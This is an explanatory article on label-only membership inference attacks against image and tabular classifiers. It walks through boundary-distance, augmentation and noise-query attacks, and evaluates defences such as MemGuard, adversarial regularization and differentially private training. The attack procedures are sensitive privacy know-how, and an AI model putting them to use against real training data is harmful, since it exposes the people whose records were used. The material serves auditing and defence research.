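# Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks

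## What membership inference is, and what the 2021 paper asked

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, which might be a patient's measurements or a list of purchases. To classify it as a *member* or *non-member* of the training data, the attacker queries the trained model (the *target model*) and studies its outputs. Auditors run the same procedure on their own models to measure how much an outsider could learn about the people in the training data.

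*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the harm with a model trained on cancer patients' morphological data (measurements of bodily form and structure) to predict how patients react to a drug. An attacker who has someone's measurements can get a prediction from the model, but it doesn't reveal whether that person has cancer, because a healthy person with the same measurements would get the same prediction. If the attacker can establish that the person's record was in the training data, however, they learn that the person had cancer, because everyone in that data did.

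Membership inference concerns only the extra risk that a person takes on by contributing data, which is separate from what any useful model reveals about people in general. Suppose a model learns a strong link between visible traits and a genetic disease. Anyone can then apply that link to a stranger, whether or not the stranger's data was used to train the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) argues that the maker of a model that generalises cannot prevent this.

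### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, state the test as a game. With a referee added for clarity, it runs as follows:

1. The referee draws a training set of n records from a population and trains the target model on it.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record at random from the training set; on tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the population.
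3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, knows n and the population's distribution, and guesses heads or tails.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's *advantage* as twice the probability of winning, minus one. Blind guessing then scores 0 and always winning scores 1. A freshly drawn record can happen to be in the training set, in which case the attacker gets no credit for recognizing it. Yeom and colleagues accept this because it should be very rare in practice, and because if the referee drew only from outside the training set, an attacker could do better by knowing which records were likely to be in it, which has nothing to do with the model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues use separate sets of equal size for members and non-members.

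Two rates describe how an attack performs. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the attack classifies as members, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it classifies as members. An attack that classifies every record as a member scores 100% on both, so neither rate means much alone.

The advantage equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. *Balanced accuracy*, the share of correct guesses when half the tested records are members, is 1/2 plus half the advantage. It is the main measure in the 2021 paper, which justifies the even split with the example of an attacker who knows that somebody took part in one of two medical studies, but not which one. Critics object that most real targets are far less than 50% likely to be members.

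### Attacks that read confidence scores

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier computes one number per class, and the softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum. This gives *confidence scores* between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The class with the highest score is the predicted label, or hard label. Given a photograph of a cat, the classifier might return 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. An attacker with *label-only access* sees only "cat".

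Overfitting makes a model's scores useful to an attacker. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data from the same population, and the difference in accuracy is the *train-test gap*. An overfit model also tends to give higher top scores to the records it trained on.

Shokri and colleagues turned this into an attack using *shadow models*, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Unlike with the target, the attacker knows exactly which records each shadow model was trained on. The attacker runs members and non-members through each shadow model, labels each resulting list of scores "in" or "out", and trains a second set of classifiers, one per class, to tell the two apart. The attacker then applies these classifiers to the target's scores to infer which records were in the target's training data.

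The method worked well on badly overfitted models. A model trained with Google's service to sort shoppers into 100 classes was 99.9% accurate on its training data and about 66% accurate on new data. Of the records the attack labeled as members of that training set, 93.5% were members. For a model of census data that was 84.8% accurate on its training data and 84.2% accurate on new data, the figure was 50.3%, about the same as random guessing.

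Models can also leak membership for reasons other than overfitting. One of the Amazon-trained models had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than Google's but leaked less, which Shokri and colleagues attributed to differences in the structure and type of model. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that hides membership information in the model's answers to special queries. An attacker who colludes with the trainer can recover membership almost perfectly, while the model generalises about as well as one trained normally.

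In *ML-Leaks* (2018), Ahmed Salem and colleagues simplified earlier attacks, first using only one shadow model and then none. Their simplest attack calls a record a member whenever the target model's highest score exceeds a threshold.

### The gap attack

One crude attack works even when the model's scores are withheld, which is the obvious defense against attacks that use them. It guesses that a record is a member if the model labels it correctly and a non-member otherwise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the *gap attack* and credit it to Yeom and colleagues, whose general version guesses "non-member" with a probability proportional to the model's loss on the record. That version reduces to the gap attack when the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one.

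Its success rate follows directly from the definitions. The attack calls a member a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly, so the true-positive rate is the training accuracy. By the same reasoning the false-positive rate is the test accuracy, the model's accuracy on new data. Balanced accuracy is therefore

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

Suppose a model has 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, and we run the attack on 100 members and 100 non-members. The attack correctly identifies all 100 members and 40 of the non-members, but mistakes the other 60 for members. That makes 140 correct guesses out of 200, or 70%.

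The gap attack needs only one query per record and no shadow model. But it cannot distinguish members from non-members among the records that the model classifies correctly, which for a good classifier is nearly all of them. When the model has 100% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy, the attack's accuracy is 52%.

### The paper and its attacker

Christopher Choquette-Choo, Florian Tramèr (then at Stanford), Nicholas Carlini (Google) and Nicolas Papernot wrote the 2021 paper. The work took place in Papernot's group at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The four researchers posted the first version on 28 July 2020, and the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2021.

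*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* asked how much an attacker who sees only labels can improve on the gap attack, and whether such an attacker can match one who sees scores. Since a single label shows only whether the model was right, any improvement requires several queries, and the paper's attacks query altered copies of the record. The paper also asked how many queries this takes, whether defences that disguise the scores (which it calls *confidence masking*) still protect anything, and which defences stop both kinds of attack.

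One candidate for the last of these is *differential privacy*, a guarantee about the training procedure as a whole. At strength ε (epsilon), it means that changing any one training record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, so one person's data hardly affects the result, but it rises to about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the guarantee is very weak.

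The attacker in the paper sees one label per query and nothing of the model's insides. In other respects this attacker is well equipped:

- The attacker holds the full record and knows its true label.
- The attacker knows the target's architecture and how its owner trained it.
- The attacker has separate data from the same distribution, on which to train a shadow model.

The one exception to this separation was CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, where the target's members served as the shadow model's non-members and vice versa. Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately kept the other assumptions from Shokri and colleagues so that the comparison would depend on what the model returns.

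Label-only access is realistic because a classifier that answers queries has to return at least a label, and a consumer product rarely needs to show more. Often the attacker won't have direct access to the model. The model may be part of a larger system that acts on its predictions, and an outsider who watches those actions can infer the label but not the confidence scores.

The other assumptions are harder to grant, especially that the attacker knows the true label. In the cancer example, the label is the patient's reaction to the drug. An attacker who knows how somebody reacted to a cancer drug hardly needs a membership attack to learn the diagnosis, so the example fits the paper's threat model poorly. "Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" says that whether an attacker knows the label depends on the application. It cites Salem and colleagues' finding that attacks without the label often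 do as well, but that finding concerns attacks that use confidence scores.

The paper also assumes that the attacker already has the records to test, and it leaves open how well the attacks work for someone who knows less about the architecture or the data. These limits matter less in an audit, since the auditor usually has the records and knows both the architecture and the data.

### Rival claims to be first

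Three groups developed label-only attacks within about a year. The first were Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2019), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. Their attacker makes 100 noisy copies of a record, has the model label each one, and uses the share of copies given each label in place of that label's confidence score. If the largest share exceeds a threshold, the attacker classifies the record as a member. A shadow model helps the attacker choose the amount of noise. On two image datasets, the attack achieved almost half the performance that full scores allowed. Rahimian and colleagues presented it as "the first attack which only relies on the predicted class label".

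Choquette-Choo and colleagues also claim "the first label-only attacks", name the gap attack as the only predecessor they know of, and cite neither of the other groups. Li and Zhang (2021) are more careful in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, which first circulated in 2020. They credit Yeom and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, call the Choquette-Choo paper concurrent work, and claim only that two specific attacks are new.

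Neither claim to be first is literally true. Shokri and colleagues had already tried cutting the output to a single label as a defence, and their attack still reached 66% accuracy on purchase records and 73% on hospital records, down from 92% and 83% with full scores. It relied on the model having assigned misclassified members and misclassified non-members to different wrong classes. The two models had test accuracies of 66% and 55%, so the gap attack could have scored at most 67% and 72.5% against them, about the same as Shokri and colleagues achieved with one label per record. Later attacks extracted more by querying altered copies of each record, and the dates give Rahimian and colleagues the better claim to having done that first.

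One of Li and Zhang's two attacks, the boundary attack, resembles an attack in the 2021 paper. In both, the attacker measures how much a record must be altered before the label changes. Li and Zhang's version assumes less, because the attacker needs no shadow data and instead sets the threshold by running the same measurement on images of random pixels, which are safe to treat as non-members.

In their transfer attack, the attacker collects data like the target's, has the target label all of it, and trains a local model on those labels. The attacker then runs the record in question through the local model, whose scores are fully visible, and calls it a member if the loss on its true label is low. The attacker never queries the target about that record. Li and Zhang found that the local model's losses differed clearly between the target's members and the non-members in the test, which is a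 little surprising because the local model was trained on neither.

Li and Zhang score attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. Against their most overfitted model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the transfer attack reached 0.94 and the gap attack 0.815. On CIFAR-100 and a set of face images, the transfer attack did little better than the gap attack. Li and Zhang attribute this to having less shadow data, but that can be only part of the reason, because increasing the shadow data for one CIFAR-100 model from 5,000 images to 42,000 raised the AUC only from about 0.78 to about 0.80.

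## Inferring membership from predicted labels alone

The labels of slightly altered copies of a record can stand in for the model's confidence in it. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes and a straight boundary between them. The model multiplies each feature of a record x by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a confidence score with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

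confidence = σ(w·x + b).

The model predicts the positive class when w·x + b is above zero, and the points where it equals zero form the decision boundary. For a record on the positive side, the straight-line distance to that boundary is

distance = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence)/‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function.

In a logistic regression model with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = 0, the record x = (1, 0.5) has w·x = 3 + 2 = 5 and confidence σ(5) = 0.993. Since ‖w‖ = 5, its distance from the boundary is 5/5 = 1. The record (0.2, 0.1) has w·x = 1, so its confidence is 0.731 and its distance is 0.2. Because ‖w‖ is the same for every record, ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore doesn't need the score. Measuring it takes only labels,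 because the distance is the size of the smallest change to the record that flips the prediction.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the formula does not hold for them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues hypothesize that the relationship still carries over, citing earlier work suggesting that networks are close to linear near the data. If they are right, members should tend to lie farther from the boundary than non-members, because models are usually more confident about the records they trained on.

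Li and Zhang checked this directly. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the average change needed to flip the label was 1.0755 for members and 0.1102 for non-members. They also used random noise to estimate a lower bound on this distance for 24 models across four image datasets. The average bound was larger for members in 23 of the 24, but the size of the gap varied a lot and was sometimes tiny (0.1036 against 0.1032 for one CIFAR-10 model). There is also a large overlap between the two groups, which the averages don't show. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* that records can lie at similar distances whether or not they are members.

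### Shifted and rotated copies

The attacker prepares all four attacks in the 2021 paper the same way. They train a shadow model, run the attack on equal numbers of its members and non-members, and keep the settings that best separate the two groups. They then apply those settings unchanged to the target model. One shadow model is enough, since using more made no significant difference in the paper's CIFAR-10 test.

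The cheapest of the four uses data augmentation, meaning the small alterations that developers often apply to training images:

1. The attacker makes copies of the image. For rotations, they turn one copy r degrees each way, which makes three queries with the original. For shifts, they make every copy whose horizontal and vertical movements add up to d pixels. There are 4d of these, so with the original the attack takes 4d + 1 queries: five for d = 1 and nine for d = 2.
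2. The attacker queries the target with each image and writes down 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A small classifier, trained on the same kind of patterns from the shadow model, turns the ones and zeros into a guess.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of ten neurons for the last step, but a simple threshold did about as well. The augmentation attack improves on the gap attack because it can distinguish between correctly classified records. For example, the model might label one cat photograph "cat" in all five positions and another "cat" only in the original position.

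The size of the shift or rotation matters. Take again the model with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, and suppose the attacker calls a record a member only if the model labels every copy correctly. Here is what might happen with 100 members and 100 non-members (the figures are invented):

- **Too small.** A tiny shift changes no labels, so the attack only reproduces the gap attack's 70% accuracy.
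- **About right.** 95 members and 48 non-members pass, and accuracy rises to 73.5%.
- **Too large.** The object has half left the frame. Only 10 members and 8 non-members pass, and accuracy drops to 51%.

In an experiment on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images, the attack beat the gap attack for rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of 1 or 2 pixels. The best settings gained 3 to 4 percentage points. An attacker can find them by trying a range of values on the shadow model, which requires no queries to the target.

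### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The boundary-distance attack estimates how far a record is from the model's decision boundary and classifies the record as a member if the distance exceeds a threshold. If the model already misclassifies the record, the attacker sets the distance to 0, because no change is needed to cause a misclassification. The attacker chooses the threshold on the shadow model and uses the same one for every record.

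To estimate the distance, the attacker uses HopSkipJump, an algorithm that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed for another purpose: finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a classifier go wrong. It needs only labels, and works as follows:

1. Mix the record with random noise, adding more until the model gets the label wrong.
2. Search the straight line between the record and this misclassified point, halving the interval each time, until the search is very close to the boundary.
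3. Try about 100 tiny random steps from there and query the label after each. Add up the steps that led to a wrong label and subtract those that led to the right one. The result points roughly straight across the boundary.
4. Jump in that direction, farther into the misclassified region. If the jump lands on a point with the correct label, halve it and try again.
5. Search the line back towards the record, as in step 2, to reach a new boundary point that is usually nearer. Then repeat from step 3, with a few more random steps in each round.

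The logistic regression example shows why the jump helps. Suppose the search for the record (1, 0.5) starts from the misclassified point (−1, 0.5). The line between them crosses the boundary at (−0.67, 0.5), which is 1.67 away from the record. A jump of length 1.67 from this crossing, perpendicular to the boundary in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), leads to (−1.67, −0.83). The line from there back to the record crosses the boundary at (0, 0), which is 1.12 away from the record. The record's true distance to the boundary is 1, and later rounds get closer to it.

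Any misclassified point gives only an upper limit on a record's distance to the decision boundary, so an unfinished search overstates that distance. For one CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues found a median distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. This does the attack little harm as long as the measured distances still tend to be larger for members than for non-members. But a threshold is valid only for the query budget at which the attacker set it. An attacker who tunes the threshold with 2,500 queries per record and then uses only 1,000 on the target will get inflated distances and classify too many non-members as members.

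The random starting point is another source of error. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, compared the ordinary search with one that starts from an image of each class in turn. For 93 of 200 records, the ordinary search ended more than 10% above the shortest distance that any of the searches found. A variant that starts from every class but reduces the work by dropping the less promising ones along the way exceeded that margin on only one record.

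The variant's better distances raised the attack's AUC on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images only from 0.629 to 0.638. The single threshold seems to be the bigger problem, because some images are so typical of their class that they lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them. Xu therefore subtracted from each image's distance the average distance of copies shifted by one pixel, as an estimate of how far away the image would be if it were a non-member. This raised the AUC to 0.715.

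How the attacker measures distance matters less. Li and Zhang tried four measures on a CIFAR-10 model. Three, including straight-line distance, gave AUCs of about 0.90. The fourth, the number of changed values regardless of how much each one changed, gave 0.74.

At least three Python packages include HopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues list CleverHans and Foolbox, and Li and Zhang used a version from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Choquette-Choo and colleagues published their own code in the *membership inference* repository, with one script that trains the target and shadow models and another that runs the attacks.

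### Random noise, and the combined attack

A simpler way to estimate the distance is to add random noise to the record many times and count how often the model still gives the correct label. Rahimian and colleagues had used much the same idea in 2019. For logistic regression and Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the expected share of correct labels is Φ(distance/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, the record at distance 1 keeps its label 84% of the time and the record at distance 0.2 only 58%.

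This attack also works on data that can't be meaningfully shifted or rotated, such as hospital or purchase records. If the features are yes-or-no values, the attacker flips each one with a small probability p instead of adding Gaussian noise. They tune s or p on the shadow model because, as with shifts, too little noise changes no labels and too much changes them all.

The combined attack measures the boundary distances of the record and its shifted copies, then feeds them all to a small neural network that the attacker trained on the shadow model. Each copy needs its own search, so the attack takes many queries. The paper's figure is about 12,500 per record, equivalent to five searches of 2,500 queries each.

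### Results on undefended models

The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, that Choquette-Choo and colleagues report for each attack on models with no defence. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, Texas holds hospital records, Location records the places people visited, and Adult is census data. The confidence-based attack follows Shokri and colleagues. A dash means the paper's tables give no result.

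| Dataset | Training records | Gap | Confidence-based | Augmentation | Boundary distance | Combined | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 83.5 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 89.2 | – |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 58.7 | – |
| Texas | 10,000 | 73.9 | 84.0 | – | – | – | 80.3 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 67.1 | 86.1 | – | – | – | 87.4 |
| Location | 1,600 | 72.1 | 92.6 | – | – | – | 89.2 |
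| Adult | 10,000 | 58.7 | 59.9 | – | – | – | 58.7 |

On every dataset, at least one label-only attack comes within 4 points of the confidence-based attack or beats it. The paper's main result is therefore that hiding confidence scores gives little protection against an attacker who can send enough queries.

However, the high CIFAR-100 figures are mostly due to the gap attack, which gets 83.5% with a single query, compared with 50% for guessing. The combined attack's 12,500 queries add only 5.7 points, so the gap attack accounts for about 85% of the combined attack's margin over guessing. Purchase is much better evidence for the new attacks, because the noise attack raises accuracy there from 67.1% to 87.4%. The gain on Location is similar, at 17.1 points. On Adult, the noise attack adds nothing to the gap attack, even with 10,000 queries per record, and access to confidence scores adds only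 1.2 points.

The boundary attack sets the distance of misclassified records to 0, which builds in the gap attack, so it could score well overall even if the distances of correctly classified records contributed nothing. Xu isolated the contribution of these distances by testing only on correctly classified records, where the gap attack can do no better than chance. The AUC of the boundary attack fell from 0.822 to 0.727 on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 5,000 images, and from 0.698 to 0.629 on one trained on 50,000. Both lower figures are well above 0.5, so distance does help to infer membership, but less than tests on all records suggest.

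In three rows of the table, a label-only attack beats the confidence-based one. Labels cannot reveal more than scores, since anyone who has the scores can read off the label, but these label-only attacks send thousands of queries, while the confidence-based attack uses the scores from just one. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not test a version of the combined attack that reads scores, but they expect that it would do about as well. The paper's tables give no margins of error, so a difference as small as 88.0 against 88.1 is not meaningful.

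Most of the attacks' errors are non-members misclassified as members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that the attacks identify nearly 100% of members. If we treat that figure as exactly 100%, a balanced accuracy of 88% implies a false-positive rate of about 24%.

### Choosing an attack by query budget

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared query costs on the CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images. The prices below use their figure of about $0.10 per 1,000 queries to a commercial service.

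| Queries per record | Attack to use | Result | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gap | The baseline | $0.0001 |
| 3 to 9 | Augmentation | 3 to 4 points above the gap attack, with the best settings | Under $0.001 |
| Up to about 300 | Noise | The best label-only attack at this budget | Up to $0.03 |
| About 2,500 | Boundary distance | Matches the confidence-based attack | $0.25 |
| About 12,500 | Combined | Beats all the others | $1.25 |

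For most image models, 2,500 queries is a sensible place to stop. With that many queries, the boundary attack already did as well as an attack with full access to the model's internals, which served as the paper's upper limit. Li and Zhang likewise found that their boundary attack stopped improving after about 2,500 queries.

Li and Zhang also argue for much smaller query budgets because 131 queries gave an AUC of 0.8228 on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model. But the gap attack reached 0.815 on the same model with one query, so the additional 130 queries raised the AUC by only about 0.008. A low-budget result therefore means little without a comparison to the gap attack.

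Testing 1,000 records with the boundary attack takes 2.5 million queries, or $250 at the price above. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the test would take about 23 hours. Auditors who run the model on their own machines face no such limit. A service might also notice thousands of nearly identical queries from an outsider, though Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread them over many accounts. Later attacks need far fewer queries. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes one that sends the target a single query per record.

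The ranking in the table also depends on how the owner trained the target model. The models in the table were trained without data augmentation, and the augmentation attack does much better against models trained with it.

### Limits of the 2021 experiments

The target models were small and badly overfitted. A gap-attack accuracy of 83.5% on CIFAR-100 implies a train-test gap of 67 points, so the model classified at most 33% of new images correctly, and few people would deploy it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues wanted to show only that labels are enough wherever attacks using confidence scores had already succeeded. They also found that every attack on CIFAR-10 got weaker as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 images, and they left larger training sets to future work.

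Xue and colleagues have since provided some of that evidence. They trained four larger networks on the full training set of each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and another image dataset, STL-10, and ran the boundary attack on all twelve models. Its balanced accuracy ranged from about 60% to 82%, and on eight of the models it beat the best of three simple attacks that use scores. So the match between labels and scores is not limited to tiny training sets. But their tables leave out the gap attack, so we can't tell how much of the 82% came from misclassified records.

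The 2021 accuracies also assume an attacker who knows the target's architecture and has similar data.

"Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks" introduces its results as covering eight datasets but names only seven: the image sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, plus Adult, Texas, Purchase and Location. This small slip may confuse anyone trying to reproduce the paper.

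## Testing privacy defences with label-only attacks

Some defences against membership inference reduce the model's overfitting, while others only hide its effect on the output. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call the second approach *confidence masking*. The developer alters the confidence scores to defeat known attacks but leaves the predicted labels unchanged or nearly unchanged. Simple versions round the scores or return only the highest few.

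### How MemGuard disguises the scores

The 2021 paper's main example is MemGuard, which Jia, Salem and colleagues introduced in *MemGuard* (2019). Attackers often use a classifier to read the scores, and MemGuard turns the scores into adversarial examples that fool it:

1. The defender trains a membership classifier on the target's scores for known members and non-members. Given a list of scores, it outputs the probability that the record is a member.
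2. For each query, the defender looks for the smallest change to the true scores that brings this probability to 0.5. The new scores must still be non-negative and sum to 1, and the same label must stay on top.
3. The defender applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. This probability is the budget divided by the size of the change, or 1 if the budget is larger.
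4. A hash of the query settles the random choice, so the same query always gets the same answer. Otherwise an attacker could repeat a query many times and work out which of the two possible answers was the true one.

In an invented example, the true scores for a photograph are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the search in step 2 changes them to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The three changes add up to 0.5, so with a budget of 0.3 the defender returns the altered scores with probability 0.6, and the top label is "cat" whether or not the scores are altered.

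The defender aims for 0.5 because an attacker who knew that the classifier was always wrong could reverse its guesses. On the Location dataset, a budget of about 0.8 was enough to make every attack that Jia and colleagues tested no better than random guessing. They required the defence to leave labels unchanged because changing even 1% of them might be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

### Why the labels still leak

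A defence that never changes a predicted label cannot affect any label-only attack. If an attacker runs the same attack on the model with and without the defence, using the same random numbers both times, the first query is identical in both runs, so the model returns the same label. The attacker chooses each later query using only the labels already returned and information they had before the attack, so the later queries and labels also match. The attacker therefore finishes both runs with the same information and makes the same guess.

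The proof does not depend on how the attack works, so it also covers attacks devised after 2021. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes one of these, LoMime, in which the attacker uses the target model's labels to build a local copy of it and then attacks the copy.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested the strongest possible version of MemGuard, which can change the scores in any way that preserves the top label. It cut the confidence-based attack's accuracy to 50.0% on CIFAR-100, MNIST, Texas, Purchase, Location and Adult. The label-only results were identical to those on the undefended models, as the proof guarantees. For example, the noise attack on Purchase still reached 87.4%. The experiment also gives an estimate of the leakage that the confidence-based attack misses, which is at least 37.4 points on Purchase but only 8.7 on Adult.

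The paper predicts that several other defences would fail but does not test them. Returning only the top few scores preserves the top label, so the proof applies directly. It also applies to rounding, except where rounding creates a tie for the highest score.

It is less clear whether label-only attacks defeat *prediction purification*, which passes the scores through a second network trained to remove information while keeping the predictions accurate. The main text of the 2021 paper describes this defence as never changing a label, but the supplement says that it offers no such guarantee. If the supplement is right, the proof does not apply. The supplement argues instead that the purified model is still a classifier with a decision boundary, so a record's distance to that boundary should reveal about as much as before. This is plausible, but confirming it would require running the attack.

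### Comparing a reported result with the gap attack

Choquette-Choo and colleagues attribute MemGuard's good results to testing it against attacks that nobody had adapted to it. The attackers tuned their classifiers on shadow models without MemGuard, so the classifiers relied on high confidence scores, which the defence then disguised.

This explanation is incomplete, because Jia and colleagues did test two adapted attacks. In one, the attacker trained on shadow-model scores with MemGuard's noise added. In the other, the attacker rounded every score to one decimal place. But both attacks, and two of the three other score-based attacks, first sorted the scores by size. Sorting discards which label each score belongs to, so these attacks couldn't determine whether the model had classified a record correctly, which is the one fact that the gap attack uses.

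The 2021 paper proposes comparing a confidence-based attack with the gap attack, which looks only at whether the model's label is right. If the confidence-based attack does significantly worse, the defence is probably masking the confidence scores. On Purchase with MemGuard, the confidence-based attack gets 50.0% and the gap attack gets 67.1%. The 50.0% figure therefore understates what the model leaks, since an attacker could do 17.1 points better by ignoring the confidence scores.

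The check needs only the training and test accuracies, which most papers publish. The table shows the results for the models that Jia and colleagues used, in percentages. CH-MNIST is a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. The gap-attack column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Best attack they ran, no defence |
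|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100.0 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 81.1 |
| Texas | 100.0 | 51.6 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| CH-MNIST | 99.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 63.3 |

In the MemGuard paper's evaluation, MemGuard with a large enough budget reduced the accuracy of every attack on Location and CH-MNIST to about 50%, which is 20 and 13 points below the gap attack, respectively. On Texas and CH-MNIST, the gap attack would have matched the paper's best attack even with no defence.

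Passing the check is weak evidence that a defence works. If a defence cut the confidence-based attack on Purchase to 67.1%, it would pass even if the noise attack still reached 87.4%. The check also has little power when the train-test gap is small. On MNIST the gap attack scores only 53.2%, so a small test could easily miss the difference from 50%. A tester still has to evaluate the defended model with a label-only attack that can beat the gap attack.

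### Adversarial regularization

Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr proposed *adversarial regularization* in 2018. It changes how the developer trains the model, which can change the labels the model predicts, so the proof does not apply.

The developer trains the model normally for a few passes through the data, then alternates between two steps. The first step trains a membership classifier to tell members from non-members using the model's scores and the true labels. The second trains the model on a batch of records, with an extra penalty when the classifier succeeds. A weight, λ, controls the size of the penalty.

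Choquette-Choo and colleagues applied this defence to CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 images, with settings that brought the confidence-based attack within 3 points of chance. The label-only attacks did significantly better because the defence had barely reduced the train-test gap. However, they beat the gap attack by at most 3 points, so the defence limited what an attacker could learn from extra queries.

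This protection lowered test accuracy to between 20% and 45%, depending on the settings, and accuracy fell below 35% once λ reached 3. An undefended model trained on the same number of images scored 49.7% in another of the paper's experiments. Where adversarial regularization protected against label-only attacks, other defences gave the same protection with much higher accuracy.

### Defences that reduce overfitting

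The same CIFAR-10 setup served to compare standard ways of reducing overfitting. With most of them, the gap attack alone still reached 60% or more, which corresponds to a train-test gap of at least 20 points. Only two consistently reduced leakage:

- **Strong L2 regularization.** The developer adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. It worked when the penalty's multiplier was 1 or more.
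- **Differentially private training.** At each training step, the developer caps the influence of every record on the update and adds random noise to the total. The usual algorithm is called DP-SGD.

Both defences made the models underfit, which greatly lowered their test accuracy. With private training, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could match the accuracy of undefended models only by letting ε rise above 100. At ε = 100, the bound e^ε is about 10^43, so the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. The model may still resist known attacks, but only testing can show whether it does.

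Transfer learning made the trade-off less severe. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-100, then adapted it to 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last layer, no attack did better than the gap attack, presumably because a single layer has little capacity to memorize individual images. Retraining the whole network gave higher accuracy but leaked more membership information.

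Combining transfer learning with private training gave the best trade-off, reducing leakage with little loss of accuracy. For developers who can't use transfer learning, the paper recommends dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The transfer learning results assume that the CIFAR-100 images used for pretraining are public. A developer whose pretraining data is also sensitive would need to protect and test that data separately.

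### Data augmentation can make leakage worse

Data augmentation can make a model more vulnerable to a label-only attack even when it reduces overfitting. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images and their shifted copies. With shifts of 5 pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the train-test gap shrank. The confidence-based and boundary-distance attacks became less accurate, but the augmentation attack became more accurate. It also did better than the confidence-based attack did on the model trained without shifts.

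This happens because the model trained on the shifted copies as well as the original image. If the image is a member, the attacker's copies are effectively members too, so the model is unusually likely to label them all correctly. The train-test gap misses this because it compares accuracy only on the original images. A smaller gap after augmentation is therefore not enough to show that the model leaks less.

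The experiment was designed to show the effect at its largest, so the models saw every shifted copy in each pass through the data, whereas developers normally pick shifts at random. The attack was strongest when the attacker's shift matched the one used in training. Attackers can often guess that shift because developers tend to use standard values for a given type and size of image.

A second experiment used a more realistic training pipeline, which reaches 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with enough data. The pipeline combined random flips, shifts of up to 4 pixels and blanked-out patches with mild L2 regularization. The attacker queried 1,000 randomly augmented copies of each image. The augmentation attack again matched or beat the confidence-based one, though the attacked models had trained on at most 10,000 images. The gap attack also improved, because these techniques raised training accuracy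 more than test accuracy.

As with the undefended models, the label-only attacker benefits from sending many more queries, and an attacker who sees scores could query the same altered copies. A tester should therefore include the alterations used in training among the queries, whether the model returns scores or only labels.

### Outliers and the most vulnerable records

A defence can protect most records well and still expose the unusual ones. To test for this, Choquette-Choo and colleagues had the attacker use a shadow model to find atypical images. The attacker compared the images' activations in the model's second-to-last layer and counted an image as an outlier if fewer than ten others had similar activations. The researchers set the similarity cutoff so that 2% of the images were outliers.

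The measure of success was precision, the share of records called members that were members. Attacking only the outliers improved precision except on models with strong L2 regularization or differentially private training. The boundary-distance attack did about as well here as the confidence-based one. These estimates are rough, because the outliers were only 2% of a few thousand images, or around a hundred.

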